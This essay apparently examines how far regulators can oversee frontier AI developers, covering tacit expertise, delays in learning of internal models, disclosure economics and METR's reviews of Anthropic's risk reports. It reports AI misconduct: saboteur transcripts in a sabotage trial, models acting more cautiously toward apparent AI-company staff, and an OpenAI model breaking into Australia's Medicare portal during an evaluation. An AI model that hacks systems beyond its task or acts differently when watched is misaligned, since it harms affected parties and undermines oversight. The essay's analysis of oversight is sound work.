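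A tester also needs to sense when a result is an artefact of the test. The cause may be as simple as a wrong answer key, but it can also be subtle. In August 2026 the non-profit laboratory Transluce gave models the same tasks while varying who the user appeared to be. Krywko reports that the models tended to answer apparent employees of AI companies more cautiously, with longer and more critical reasoning, although the effects were small on average. A developer's own staff may therefore see slightly more cautious behaviour than the public does. Older models sometimes revealed in their reasoning that they had recognised the user, but newer ones no longer do, so testers have fewer clues that this is happening. A system card could state who ran each test, but it could hardly convey the hunch that led someone to recheck one surprising number and accept another.

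Anthropic's sabotage trial came close to measuring skill at reading transcripts, when Samuel Bowman caught two saboteurs that the automated auditor had missed. However, it compared a skilled person with a machine, not with an unskilled person. Part of Bowman's method, starting with the worst-scoring transcripts, is easy to write down. Recognising sabotage in them is harder to explain, because it depends on knowing what ordinary work at Anthropic looks like and which oddities are harmless. A published report normally gives counts and a few excerpts, so readers can see that an excerpt is alarming but can't tell whether similar things turn up every day.

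The same problem probably affects anyone who tries to judge from outside whether a training run is going wrong. Even if a company handed over every chart and log, an official would lack the memory of earlier runs that helps an engineer tell a temporary fluctuation from a serious problem. This is an inference from the weapons designers, because AI engineers have said little in public about how they make this judgment. Experienced engineers can also miss problems. OpenAI recognised what had gone wrong in one of its training runs only after the attack on Hugging Face.

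Somebody must also decide which internal worries are serious. When a weapon component was nicked or scratched in production, the plant sent a report to the weapons laboratory, where a designer judged whether the defect mattered. MacKenzie writes that in the late 1980s Livermore's designers were processing 150 to 200 of these reports a month for each weapon system. An AI company's alerts and tickets somewhat resemble those reports. A regulator with copies of them all would know what the staff had noticed and when, but not how worried the person behind a given ticket was or whether that person's worries usually turned out to be justified. The staff can also misjudge a worry, as OpenAI's on-call responders did in June, so a regulator has to be able to challenge the insiders' judgement as well as learn from it.

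### How much skill does a regulator need?

An official may be able to challenge a judgement that she could not make herself. Collins and his colleague Robert Evans call the ability to discuss a practice without performing it interactional expertise, and distinguish it from contributory expertise, the ability to do the work. Physics World's *Spot the physicist* describes people with interactional expertise as fluent in the language of a specialism but not in its practice.

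Collins tested the idea on himself. After more than 30 years of studying gravitational-wave physicists, he answered seven questions an expert had set about their subject. As *Faking it for physicists* (2006) reports, his answers convinced a panel of physicists that he was an experienced member of the field. *Experiments with interactional expertise* describes more of these imitation games. People who had thoroughly absorbed a group's language talked just like its practitioners, but judges could identify people who hadn't.

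Peer reviewers and research committees already rely on interactional expertise, and much of a regulator's work resembles theirs. An official who has it can ask which elicitation methods the developer abandoned, and can notice when the answer doesn't make sense. But the imitation games test only how people talk, and a person who talks like a physicist might still fail to notice a broken detector. Fluent talkers also can't pass on the practice. Collins reported in his 1985 book *Changing Order* that nobody managed to build a TEA laser when their informant was a "middle man" who had not built one. An institute that runs its own tests therefore needs people who have done elicitation themselves.

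Chiodo goes further, arguing that an audit team must match the development team role for role and that it cannot audit a role it lacks. That seems too strict for an office that reviews evidence, since Collins could question physicists closely without being one. It is more reasonable for a body that intends to repeat the developer's work. Both kinds of expertise take time to acquire, and the language of AI changes faster than the language of gravitational-wave physics did.

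### Can outsiders learn by using the model?

A model, unlike a laser or a bomb, is a file, and anyone can copy and run it if the developer publishes the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. The developer can also let others use it over the internet. The weapons designers had few nuclear tests, each of them very expensive, and could not put their instruments inside the bomb, where they most wanted them. People who test a model can try thousands of prompts in a day and see every answer. They can build their own feel for it, and may do better than the developer on subjects they know more about. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* notes that outside evaluators bring specialised knowledge and think of new ways to probe a system.

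This is a good argument, and it probably holds for most of elicitation and a fair part of transcript reading, but it depends on outsiders having enough time. SecureBio, a non-profit that evaluates models' biological abilities, agreed with OpenAI on five working days to test GPT-6 Astra before its release, but received four. A voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted states that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Some of what testers learn on one model must carry over to the next, but four days is very little time to discover what is new.

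Using a finished model also teaches people little about training one. Outsiders can train small models, which surely helps. MacKenzie and Spinardi likewise accept that bomb designers could draw on skills from neighbouring fields such as civilian nuclear power. But small-scale experience can mislead. Los Alamos first studied plutonium in tiny samples from laboratory cyclotrons. In the spring of 1944, its scientists found that plutonium from reactors, the only source large enough for a bomb, gave off many more stray neutrons. A gun-type plutonium bomb would probably have fizzled, so the laboratory abandoned the design that July. Frontier training may involve similar surprises that only a few companies have encountered, and no regulator can afford to practise at that scale. Outsiders also can't practise on models that a company keeps to itself, or gain first-hand experience of its past near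 misses.

### How know-how moves

Collins mapped twelve links between laboratories through which the TEA laser reached Britain. Four involved someone moving for a long period, and the rest depended on visits and telephone calls. Regulators can use much the same means to learn from developers.

Hiring gives regulators the most knowledge at once, because people who have worked on frontier training bring experience that outsiders can't otherwise get, but they also bring old loyalties. Robin Bloomfield, who has worked on nuclear safety and on AI evaluation for the British government, told NPR that evaluators with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths with the companies during their careers.

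An official on secondment (lent for a fixed period) to a developer's testing team could learn as young weapons designers did, by showing results to senior colleagues and hearing their assessments. If a trained physicist needed five years of this to become useful, an official who stays for a few months will mostly gain interactional expertise, which would still be worth having.

Joint work exposes choices that neither side would think to write down. If a developer and a testing institute evaluate the same model and get different scores, they have to find out what each did differently. The comparison would also provide some of the missing evidence on how much skill affects a score.

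Conversation is the easiest method, and even very good documents don't replace it. One article on the TEA laser was unusually thorough, with scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers. An American laboratory that wanted to follow it first phoned the authors to check the tolerances, and after the call decided to make the electrodes from graphite instead of aluminium. An official with a system card and the phone number of the person who ran the tests is in a similar position if the company lets its staff talk freely. Collins told Physics Today that remote meetings work reasonably well among people who already know each other, so it would help if the official and the tester had met.

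The developer can limit what the regulator learns in all of these arrangements except hiring. Nearly all the laser laboratories told Collins that anyone could look around whenever they liked, but some showed visitors only part of the apparatus. The knowledge also goes out of date. Skills decay when people stop practising them, and models change much faster than bombs did, so an official who left a frontier developer in 2024 may not know how it trains its models now.

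## How far behind the newest models do regulators see?

Officials who have never worked for a developer can be out of date too, because the models they can examine are rarely the newest. Developers use their models internally before releasing them, and never release some at all. In three cases from 2026 with public dates, outsiders learned about a new model, or something it had done, eleven days to twelve weeks after the event.

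Internal deployment is a developer's use of a model inside the company. Kwon and Casper point out in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) that employees often work with versions that have fewer safeguards than the public ones, including "helpful-only" models that comply with any request. An internal model may also have permissions that customers' chatbots don't, such as running code on the company's servers or starting training runs. Some of the riskiest uses of a model can therefore happen before any regulator has seen it.

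### When a regulator first hears of a model

A developer learns about a new model gradually. During training, it saves checkpoints, tests them and reviews what the model does in its practice tasks. Once a version seems good enough, engineers start using it in their coding tools. Outside testers may get it later, followed by partners or customers.

The table shows what a regulator would hear at each stage. The legal column follows Kwon and Casper's reading of the laws as they stood in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act does not take effect until January 2027.

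| Stage | Under voluntary practice | Under law |
|---|---|---|
| Training | A private briefing, if the developer chooses to give one | New York will register the company, but not its individual models |
| Internal use | Briefings, and sometimes early access for an outside evaluator | California and New York provide for confidential quarterly summaries of the risks from internal use; the EU gets a high-level description of the company's safety processes |
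| Pre-release testing | Access for government testers, in the United States for up to 30 days | The same summaries as during internal use |
| Release | A system card | A detailed report to the EU; public transparency reports in California and New York |
| After a serious incident | A message to those affected, when the developer sees fit | A report within 15 days in California or 72 hours in New York, and sooner if lives are at risk |

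If a developer's staff start using a model the day after the company submits a quarterly summary, about three months can pass before the next one. That summary won't include the underlying test data.

### Two models from 2026

Anthropic saw during training that Claude Mythos Preview was likely to be unusually capable. For the first time, the company held a model back from wide internal use for 24 hours while staff ran about a dozen quick checks for dangerous behaviour. It opened the model to employees on February 24. Forty-two days later, on April 7, it published a system card and gave a small number of partners access to the model for cyber defence, but did not release it generally.

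American officials heard about the model in between. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported on March 29 that Anthropic was privately warning top officials that Mythos made large-scale cyberattacks much more likely. Fortune (2026) wrote on April 10 that the warnings had begun at least a month earlier. The officials were therefore at most five weeks behind Anthropic's staff, and perhaps two weeks or less.

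Agencies that are warned about a model don't always get access to it, however. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic’s Mythos is moving between governments faster than regulators can agree* (2026), Anthropic briefed the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) before the announcement, and the NSA received access to the model. CISA helps protect everything from banks to power plants, but Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported on April 21 that it still did not have the model. By then, Anthropic's employees had been using Mythos for eight weeks.

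Early access would not have been enough either. An official who read the results of Anthropic's 24-hour review on February 24 would have been up to date but would not have learned of the model's most concerning behaviours. Anthropic acknowledges in the system card that the review missed them and that they emerged only as it monitored later internal use. They were rare, and the review included too few of the long tasks in which Anthropic most expected trouble.

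OpenAI's unreleased mathematics model became public much faster. N+'s *¿En Qué Consiste el Problema del Milenio 'Navier Stokes'?* relays OpenAI's statement that it had been training the model since August 28. That presumably means a late stage of training, because on September 1 the company set the model to work on the open Millennium Prize problems, mathematics problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, quotes OpenAI's account that the agents reached a result after about 88 hours. The result was a proof that the standard equations for fluid motion can break down.

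OpenAI announced the proof on September 8 and called the model "significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra", according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Claims 'Internal AI Model' Just Cracked A $1 Million Math Mystery*. A regulator who relied on public announcements would have learned of the model eleven days after the date OpenAI gave for the start of training. But OpenAI had a famous result to show, and rival mathematicians had published a related one the night before. If the model had turned out to be exceptionally good at breaking into computers, OpenAI would have had much less reason to announce it that week.

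### What a delay costs

How much a delay matters depends on how quickly models improve. One common measure is a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do tasks that the model completes half the time. If time horizons double every D months, the newest models have a time horizon 2^(L/D) times as long as that of the models a regulator L months behind has seen.

If the task length that models can handle doubles every four months, the newest models' limit is about 1.7 times what a regulator three months behind would know of, 2.8 times at six months and 8 times at twelve. If a developer's newest internal model can handle 16-hour tasks, the regulator would know only of models that can handle tasks of about nine and a half hours, a little under six hours or two hours, respectively.

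The four-month figure comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026). UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026) gives 4.2 months, for tasks that models complete 80% of the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (January 2026) gives 89 days for models since 2024 but 196 days for the whole series since 2019. The choice between these two figures makes a large difference for anyone far behind.

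| Doubling time | 3 months behind | 6 months behind | 12 months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days (METR, since 2024) | 2.0 times | 4.1 times | 17 times |
| 4 months (Anthropic) | 1.7 times | 2.8 times | 8 times |
| 196 days (METR, since 2019) | 1.4 times | 1.9 times | 3.6 times |

Researchers also disagree about the pace for other reasons. In March 2026 METR corrected its method, which lowered its measurements for recent models by up to 20%. It also considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and the newest models are in that range. In addition, a model that handles tasks twice as long doesn't necessarily pose twice the risk.

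At a steady pace of one doubling every four months, the 42 days between Mythos's internal debut and its announcement correspond to a factor of only about 1.3. This probably understates what outsiders were missing, because Anthropic found that the model's gains exceeded the previous trend. When progress is uneven, an average rate is a poor guide to any six-week period.

### Three gaps in the rules

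Laws could shorten these delays, but Kwon and Casper find three gaps in the ones they examined. They looked at the EU's AI Act with its code of practice, the California and New York laws, and the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill in the US Congress.

Laws often leave unclear whether they cover internal use. The federal bill defines deployment as giving someone access outside the developer's custody, so its ban on deploying a model that breaks the rules would not apply to one kept in-house. California's and New York's laws do cover internal use, but one of their main triggers is a developer using a model "extensively", which neither law defines. OpenAI's September effort involved roughly 10,000 agents but lasted less than a week, so whether it was extensive is arguable. The EU's Act seems to cover systems that a company puts into service for its own use, though it exempts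 those built solely for scientific research, and nobody has yet tested that boundary.

The rules also rely on fixed assessments of systems that keep changing. Companies release products in versions, and customers complain if a product changes too often, but a company can retrain an internal model every day. In Kwon and Casper's example, a developer assesses a model in January, then spends February training it further and connecting it to new tools. By March it may be a substantially different system, yet each change may have been too small to require a new disclosure. In both the EU and the American states, the company largely decides which changes are big enough to count.

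The remaining gap is that developers know more about their models than regulators do, and Kwon and Casper think internal deployment both widens this gap and changes its nature. Once a model is on sale, regulators can learn about it from users, researchers, journalists and competitors, regardless of what the developer discloses, but they have none of these sources for an internal model.

This leads to a circular problem. A regulator normally works in a fixed order:

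1. It establishes that an activity falls within its jurisdiction.
2. It compels the company to disclose information.
3. It assesses whether the company has complied, and enforces the rules if not.

For an internal model, the first step depends on facts that only the company has, such as how much computing power went into training, what the model can do and whether staff are using it. The regulator can't make the company disclose those facts until that step is complete. The federal bill would let officials request code, training data and model weights, but they would first need to know whom to ask and what to ask for. Kwon and Casper note that a company could run a powerful internal system for years in breach of the bill's duty to take part, and nobody would find out unless an employee spoke up or the company released it.

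The argument is strongest for a company that nobody has heard of. A regulator knows to ask OpenAI and Anthropic, which are well known for building frontier models, but it may not know which systems they have. New York's register lists developers but not their systems. The circularity comes from how these laws are written, and a legislature could remove it by requiring developers to report every internal model above a certain size without waiting for a request. Kwon and Casper also think the problem is solvable, and point out that American nuclear plants have government inspectors on site with live access to monitoring data.

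### The Medicare portal

A government can be late to learn even about what happens on its own computers. On June 18, 2026 (early on June 19 in Australia), an unreleased OpenAI model was researching public spending on medicine as part of an evaluation. It tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency, then turned to the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. It found a way to run commands on the portal's server without a password, and read internal program files and settings. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the model reached patients' records.

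Nobody in Australia noticed. OpenAI discovered the breach only after the attack on Hugging Face in July, when it went back through billions of its agents' training and test runs. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on emails and text messages tabled in the Australian parliament, gives this sequence:

- By August 12, OpenAI's security team had documented the breach internally.
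- On September 10, OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, at an address meant for security tip-offs from the public.
- On September 11, almost 36 hours after the email arrived, the agency's staff found it.
- On September 15, they confirmed the vulnerability and took the portal offline.
- On September 19, the prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learned of the breach.

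Prime Minister Anthony Albanese publicly disclosed the hack of an Australian government health portal on September 24. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) described it as possibly the first known case of an AI agent hacking a government website.

The prime minister's office learned of the breach about 93 days after it happened. OpenAI itself did not know for up to 55 of those days. It then knew for at least 29 days before telling the government, and the news took another nine days to reach the prime minister's office through the Australian bureaucracy. A law requiring immediate notice would have removed OpenAI's delay in reporting the breach, but not the time it took to discover it.

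On October 6 OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon (not the Kwon of Kwon and Casper), apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting those affected. He also agreed that the breach might not have been discovered without OpenAI's email. The government is now investigating why its own systems did not detect it.

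Ministers called the impact minor, and this is only one case, but it shows how much officials can gain from being told where to look. Once Services Australia had the email, its staff could search their own logs to check OpenAI's account of what happened, which they had no reason to do before. OpenAI now says it will notify affected parties even when it has only partial information. KBC's *OpenAI admits response to Australian government hacks ‘not good enough’* reports that OpenAI alerted the government of New South Wales to a later hack within 48 hours.

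### Why developers keep quiet before release

Developers have several reasons, some of them good, for saying little about unreleased models. One is security. An internal model may be worth more to a thief than anything the company sells, and a detailed account of its safeguards could help an attacker, or even the model itself, get around them. This is a strong argument against publishing the details but a weaker one against telling a regulator in confidence, although sharing them with anyone adds another way for them to leak.

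Competition is another reason, as the mathematics model shows. Rumours that others had solved two of the prize problems, in work not yet published, were enough for OpenAI to begin its own effort and commit thousands of agents and millions of dollars to it. OpenAI later traced the rumours to a mathematician at New York University and his collaborator, who works for Anthropic. News that a rival had moved much of its computing power to an internal model could plausibly have a similar effect.

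Early findings can also be wrong or soon out of date. Anthropic found several recurring problems in early versions of Mythos that had largely improved in the final one, so a regulator with only the early results would have misjudged the finished model. Jason Kwon gave a similar reason for the silence over Medicare. But a developer can label a finding as provisional, and Services Australia could have closed the hole in its portal without knowing why the model had used it.

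### What developers could report

Even a willing developer might not know what to put in a report on internal use, because no standard procedure exists. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers answer a list of questions about the capabilities of their internal models, how staff use them, what safeguards apply and who governs their use. The questions cover any model that does sensitive work inside the company, such as writing training code or testing other models, even if customers can use it too.

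Charnock and colleagues recognise that a company may not answer every question on their list, so they would start with four:

- Which worrying behaviours does the company monitor for, and what will it do if it sees them?
- How do the internal models' abilities differ from those of the public ones?
- What safeguards apply to the internal models?
- What share of the changes to the training process does a human expert review, and how?

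The last question is probably the most revealing, because it would show how far a company already lets its models shape their successors. Developers would report every 90 days, or sooner if their use of internal models changed significantly. The public would get a summary, while regulators and trusted evaluators would receive the sensitive details in confidence. This arrangement would address much of the security and competition case for secrecy.

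The main weakness is that outsiders could not easily verify the reports. Charnock and colleagues argue that developers have little incentive to mislead, because others can later hold what they publish against them. That should deter false statements about anything likely to become public, but much of what happens inside a company never does. Some outside checking is possible. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, although any of the companies could have withdrawn without the public learning of it.

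Charnock and colleagues do not estimate how much staff and time the reporting would take, though they expect most of the work to come at the start. They have not yet defined the "significant change" that would trigger an early report, and until someone does, developers would decide when one is due. They acknowledge that companies might rush their reports if these triggers were frequent.

Regulators would probably not have learned of the Medicare breach through this system. OpenAI was testing the model at the time, not using it for its own work, so a report on internal deployment would not have had to mention it. Even if the rules had covered the test, a report due 90 days after the breach would have arrived on September 16, six days after OpenAI's email.

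## How far can a regulator trust what a developer reports about itself?

A regulator usually can't tell whether a developer's report is complete, but it has reason to trust some parts more than others. A developer's admission that a model is dangerous generally deserves more weight than its assurance that a model is safe, and a result that outsiders can reproduce deserves more than either. Economists explained why in the early 1980s. Studies of factories, banks and drug companies show how distorted companies' self-reports can be, and the shorter record of AI developers looks broadly similar.

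### Reports that nobody can check

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, modelled an informed sender who reports to a less informed receiver, whose decision then affects them both. Economists call this cheap talk when the sender can say anything at no cost and the receiver can't verify it. With a developer as the sender and a regulator as the receiver, a simple version works as follows:

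- The risk from a new model, t, is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, and only the developer knows it.
- The regulator chooses how strict to be, y, and wants y to equal the risk. Its loss is (y − t)².
- The developer wants y to be lower than the risk by an amount b. Its loss is (y − (t − b))².

The number b measures the conflict of interest. A developer with b = 0.1 still wants strict treatment for a dangerous model, but slightly less strict than the regulator would choose.

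If the regulator believed any exact figure, a developer whose model has a risk of 0.5 would report 0.4 to get the treatment it prefers. The regulator would learn to add 0.1, the developer would start subtracting more, and soon the regulator could not infer anything about the risk from an exact figure.

Rough statements can still be credible. When b = 0.1, the developer can credibly say only whether the risk is below or above 0.7. The regulator responds with the midpoint of the range, which is 0.35 for "below 0.7" and 0.85 for "above 0.7".

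The cut-off, c, depends on the developer's preferences. A developer whose risk is exactly c must be indifferent between the two responses, so the strictness it prefers, c − b, must lie halfway between c/2 and (1 + c)/2. This gives c = 1/2 + 2b, which is 0.7 when b is 0.1. A developer with a risk of 0.8 would then prefer a strictness of 0.7. Falsely saying "below 0.7" would get it 0.35, which is further from what it wants than the 0.85 it gets by telling the truth, so it has no reason to lie.

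With these two messages from a mildly biased source, the regulator's mean squared error is 0.031, compared with 0.083 if it hears nothing, a reduction of more than 60%. Jiang's lecture *Module 4* (2025) gives the general formulas. With N credible messages, the error is 1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3, and the largest possible N is the highest whole number for which 2N(N − 1)b is below 1.

| Conflict of interest, b | Most messages the developer can credibly send | Regulator's mean squared error |
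|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.003 |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.016 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 0.031 |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.061 |
| 0.25 or more | 1, which conveys nothing | 0.083 |

In this model, a developer's report of low risk is less precise than a report of high risk. "Below 0.7" covers most of the scale, while "above 0.7" narrows the risk to the top 30%. At b = 0.2 the cut-off rises to 0.9, so a report of low risk rules out only the top 10%. Jiang describes a related result in which investors can believe bad news but not good news from stock analysts, some of whom may have an interest in promoting a share. By the same reasoning, developers' statements in 2025 that they could not rule out helping novices build biological weapons were more informative than a system card with no worrying findings.

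A developer may not always gain by looking safe. If it is courting investors or defence customers, it may have some reason to exaggerate how dangerous its models are, because dangerous models also look capable. A regulator needs to know whether a developer is likely to overstate or understate the danger before correcting for that bias.

The model also shows only what honest reporting could achieve. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, points out that there is always another equilibrium, in which the sender's words are meaningless and the receiver ignores them. Both the developer and the regulator would prefer to avoid it. The developer's expected loss equals the regulator's plus b², so both do better when the regulator can learn something from the developer's reports.

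If a developer wants as little oversight as possible regardless of the risk, its statements about a single risk are not credible, but its comparison of two risks may be. In one of Wolitzky's examples, a seller has two products and the buyer will take at most one. The seller only wants to make a sale, so it gains nothing by lying about which product is better, and telling the buyer raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. A developer could similarly tell a regulator whether its model is more dangerous in biology or in hacking. However, Wolitzky doubts that such results are robust. If the developer disliked oversight of biology even slightly more than oversight of hacking, that preference could determine its answer.

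### Claims that others can check

Outsiders can check some of a developer's claims. For example, anyone with access to a released model can rerun a public benchmark to check the score the company reported. In 1981 Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately analysed this kind of disclosure, in which a company may stay silent but can't lie.

A regulator can learn nothing from the unverifiable claims of a developer that wants as little oversight as possible. But if such developers can prove how risky they are, and the regulator assumes that silent companies have an average risk of 0.5, every developer below 0.5 will publish. The remaining silent companies then average 0.75, so those below 0.75 will publish as well. This continues until only the riskiest company has nothing to gain by publishing. Economists call this unravelling, and a regulator can bring it about without any legal power, just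 by treating silence as a sign of high risk.

Economists have proposed several explanations for why companies don't publish everything. One is that disclosure can harm a company, for example by weakening its security. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold even information whose release would not hurt the business. One of his answers was that outsiders may not know whether the manager has the information.

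Suppose that three-quarters of developers have run a certain test, and that the rest can't prove they haven't. Developers that found a risk above 0.67 keep quiet. Half of the silent developers then have no result, and their risk averages 0.5. The other half are hiding a bad result, and their risk averages 0.83. The regulator's best estimate for any silent developer is therefore 0.67, so one that measured a risk of 0.95 gets much milder treatment than it should. Even if 99% of developers run the test, those with results above about 0.91 can still hide them.

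A developer may run an internal hacking test on a dozen checkpoints, with different prompts and tools, and no outsider has a list of the runs. If a system card contains no result for the test, the company may never have run it, may have dropped it because it was broken, or may have left out a result it disliked. Because outsiders can't tell which, a company that expects a bad result also has a reason not to run the test. A regulator could remove much of this ambiguity by having developers register their planned tests in advance, as drug companies register clinical trials, because a missing result would then be noticeable.

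Unravelling also requires the audience to be suspicious enough when information is missing. In *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021), people played a disclosure game in a laboratory. Senders disclosed favourable information and withheld unfavourable information, much as the theory predicts, but many receivers were not sceptical enough about what senders left out unless they received repeated feedback. AI regulators rarely get such feedback. When they do, it is usually because an incident has revealed something a company did not mention.

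### Factories, banks and drug companies

Neither theory shows how biased real reports are. The best evidence on that comes from industries where researchers could compare companies' reports with other data.

In the Indian state of Gujarat, large industrial plants had to choose and pay private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment on 473 plants. For about half of them, the researchers instead assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent technicians repeated some of those auditors' measurements, and in the second year the auditors earned more for accuracy.

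Under the old system, auditors typically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. The changes made them much more honest. According to a summary of *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors*, the share of readings that falsely showed a plant within the limit fell by 23 percentage points, or 80%, which implies a drop from about 29% to 6%. Reported pollution was 50 to 70% higher than under the old system. The plants then cut actual pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, and the reductions came from the worst polluters.

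This evidence is unusually strong because plants were assigned to the systems at random. It doesn't show which change mattered most, because the researchers introduced them together. It also concerns smoke and waste water, which a second technician can measure again. A second evaluator of a frontier model may get a different answer because they used a different prompt, so a lenient evaluator would be harder to catch.

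*A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) proposes something similar for AI. Developers would pay perhaps 0.05% of their capital spending on general-purpose AI into a fund, which would choose and pay the assessors. The paper estimates the contribution at $10 million to $50 million per leading company. The fund would reproduce Gujarat's central pool, but it would still need some equivalent of the repeat measurements, because an assessor not paid directly by the company can still be careless or wrong.

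Banks offer a closer parallel to developers that assess their own models. A bank must finance part of its lending with its shareholders' money, and riskier loans require more of it. From 2007, German regulators let banks that met certain conditions estimate the risk with their own statistical models. The banks moved their loan portfolios to the new system in stages, so *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation* (Behn, Haselmann and Vig, 2022) could compare loans under both systems in the same years.

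The default rates that the banks estimated for regulators were 0.5 to 1 percentage points below the actual rates. Loans made under the new system defaulted more often than those under the old one, yet the banks set aside less capital for them. The financial crisis hardly explains this difference, because both groups of loans went through it, though it could explain why everyone's forecasts were too optimistic.

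The banks also charged higher interest on the loans they had reported as safer. Behn and colleagues conclude that the banks knew about the extra risk and priced it in. A regulator can likewise compare what an AI company reports with how it spends its own money. If a developer states that its model can't do a junior researcher's job but has stopped hiring junior researchers, the regulator has good reason to ask why.

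Sponsored drug research shows how a bias can survive checks on quality. The Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) combined 75 papers that compared drug and device studies by who paid for them. Industry-sponsored studies were 27% more likely to find that the product worked and 34% more likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. Yet they did no worse than the others on most standard measures of how well a study was run, and they did better at keeping patients and doctors unaware of who got which treatment.

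Part of the gap may arise because companies sponsor products that are more likely to work. But the conclusions of sponsored studies also matched their own results less often than those of other studies. A sponsor can influence the outcome without falsifying anything, such as by comparing its drug with a weak rival or leaving a disappointing trial unpublished. An AI developer has similar freedom when it chooses the tasks, how much effort to put into eliciting the model's capabilities, and which people to compare the model with. An official who checks only that each test followed its stated procedure would miss all of these choices.

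### Late cards and other people's checkpoints

Nobody can calculate the average bias in AI developers' reports, because there is no equivalent of the German default rates to check them against. The known cases are those that outsiders noticed, and they probably overrepresent mistakes about released models, which outsiders can test.

Several reports arrived late or not at all. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its model card, Google's version of a system card, about three weeks later. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 and published its model card about six weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model.

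In the disclosure models, a sceptical official should treat a missing card as a bad sign. In practice, a card may be missing because the tests were unfinished, the results were embarrassing, or the staff were busy with the launch. The company may also decide that the model doesn't need a card, as happened with GPT-4.1. California has since required large developers to publish a transparency report with each new frontier model, which removes some of these excuses.

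Other reports were accurate, but about a model that the public never got. In December 2024 OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved more than 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions. Epoch AI, the research organisation behind the test, measured about 10% when it tested the released version in April 2025. The original run had used more computing power, and the released model was a different version tuned for everyday use. That same month, Meta advertised that Llama 4 Maverick ranked second on a popular chatbot leaderboard, but it had achieved this with an experimental version optimised for conversation. When the leaderboard's operators added the released version, it ranked far lower.

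Both companies had given some indication that the versions or settings were unusual, so it would be unfair to call the claims false, but a hurried reader would have drawn the wrong conclusion. The discrepancies made the models look more capable, as one would expect in advertising. In a safety test, a developer would instead be tempted to understate a model's abilities, because a low score would be reassuring even if it came from an unrepresentative checkpoint. Outsiders caught both discrepancies because they could use the released models.

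### What METR found in Anthropic's risk reports

A regulator can also ask someone to review the developer's argument. Anthropic publishes risk reports, which list test results and also argue that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. It has let METR review several of them with access to nonpublic material. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) covered Claude Opus 4 and 4.1, and two reviews in 2026 covered Claude Opus 4.6. METR agreed with Anthropic's main conclusion every time but was increasingly critical of the reasoning.

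The most critical of these is METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). Anthropic had argued that Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research, in AI or other fields. The model did so well on most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work that they could no longer rule much out, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

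The main question was whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic within three months, given modest improvements to its tools. METR found several problems with the survey:

- The most sceptical answer available was "unlikely", which Anthropic defined as a chance below 50%. An employee who thought the chance was 40% and one who thought it was zero would have ticked the same box.
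- Five of the 16 initially gave a different answer. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify what they meant, but not the people whose answers implied low risk.
- The survey's title and introduction told employees that it would help decide whether the model had reached a higher risk level. The table with the main question asked about abilities that "we don't expect to see".
- People are poor judges of how much AI helps them. In a trial that METR ran in 2025, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed that the tools had made them about 20% faster.

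METR had seen summaries of the follow-up conversations and had no reason to think Anthropic had pressed anyone hard. But even a survey designed in good faith could have favoured the answer the company hoped for, just as a drug trial with a weak comparison can favour the drug.

The argument built on the survey also had gaps. Anthropic treated AI research as an early warning for other fields because it assumed a model would automate AI research before, say, dangerous biology. METR thought this assumption was probably right but wanted Anthropic to justify it. METR also pointed out that a model could do all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people chose the research direction. This would fall short of full automation but might still speed up AI progress enough to be dangerous.

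METR would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone. It accepted the conclusion because of its own tests of Opus 4.6 and because the model had been on sale for months without credible reports that it was automating any risky field of science. In its March review of Anthropic's report on sabotage by the same model, METR also wrote that it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks with no major incident.

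So Anthropic seems to have been right, but a regulator could not have established this from the company's reports. The reassuring evidence from public use came only after the release. An official deciding beforehand whether the model was safe to sell would have had the survey, the company's other internal evidence and whatever test results outsiders had managed to get.

The reviews also take time. METR began reviewing the research section on March 6 and published its review nine weeks later, on May 8. By then, Anthropic's employees had been using the stronger Claude Mythos Preview for ten weeks, and neither the section nor METR's review covered that model.

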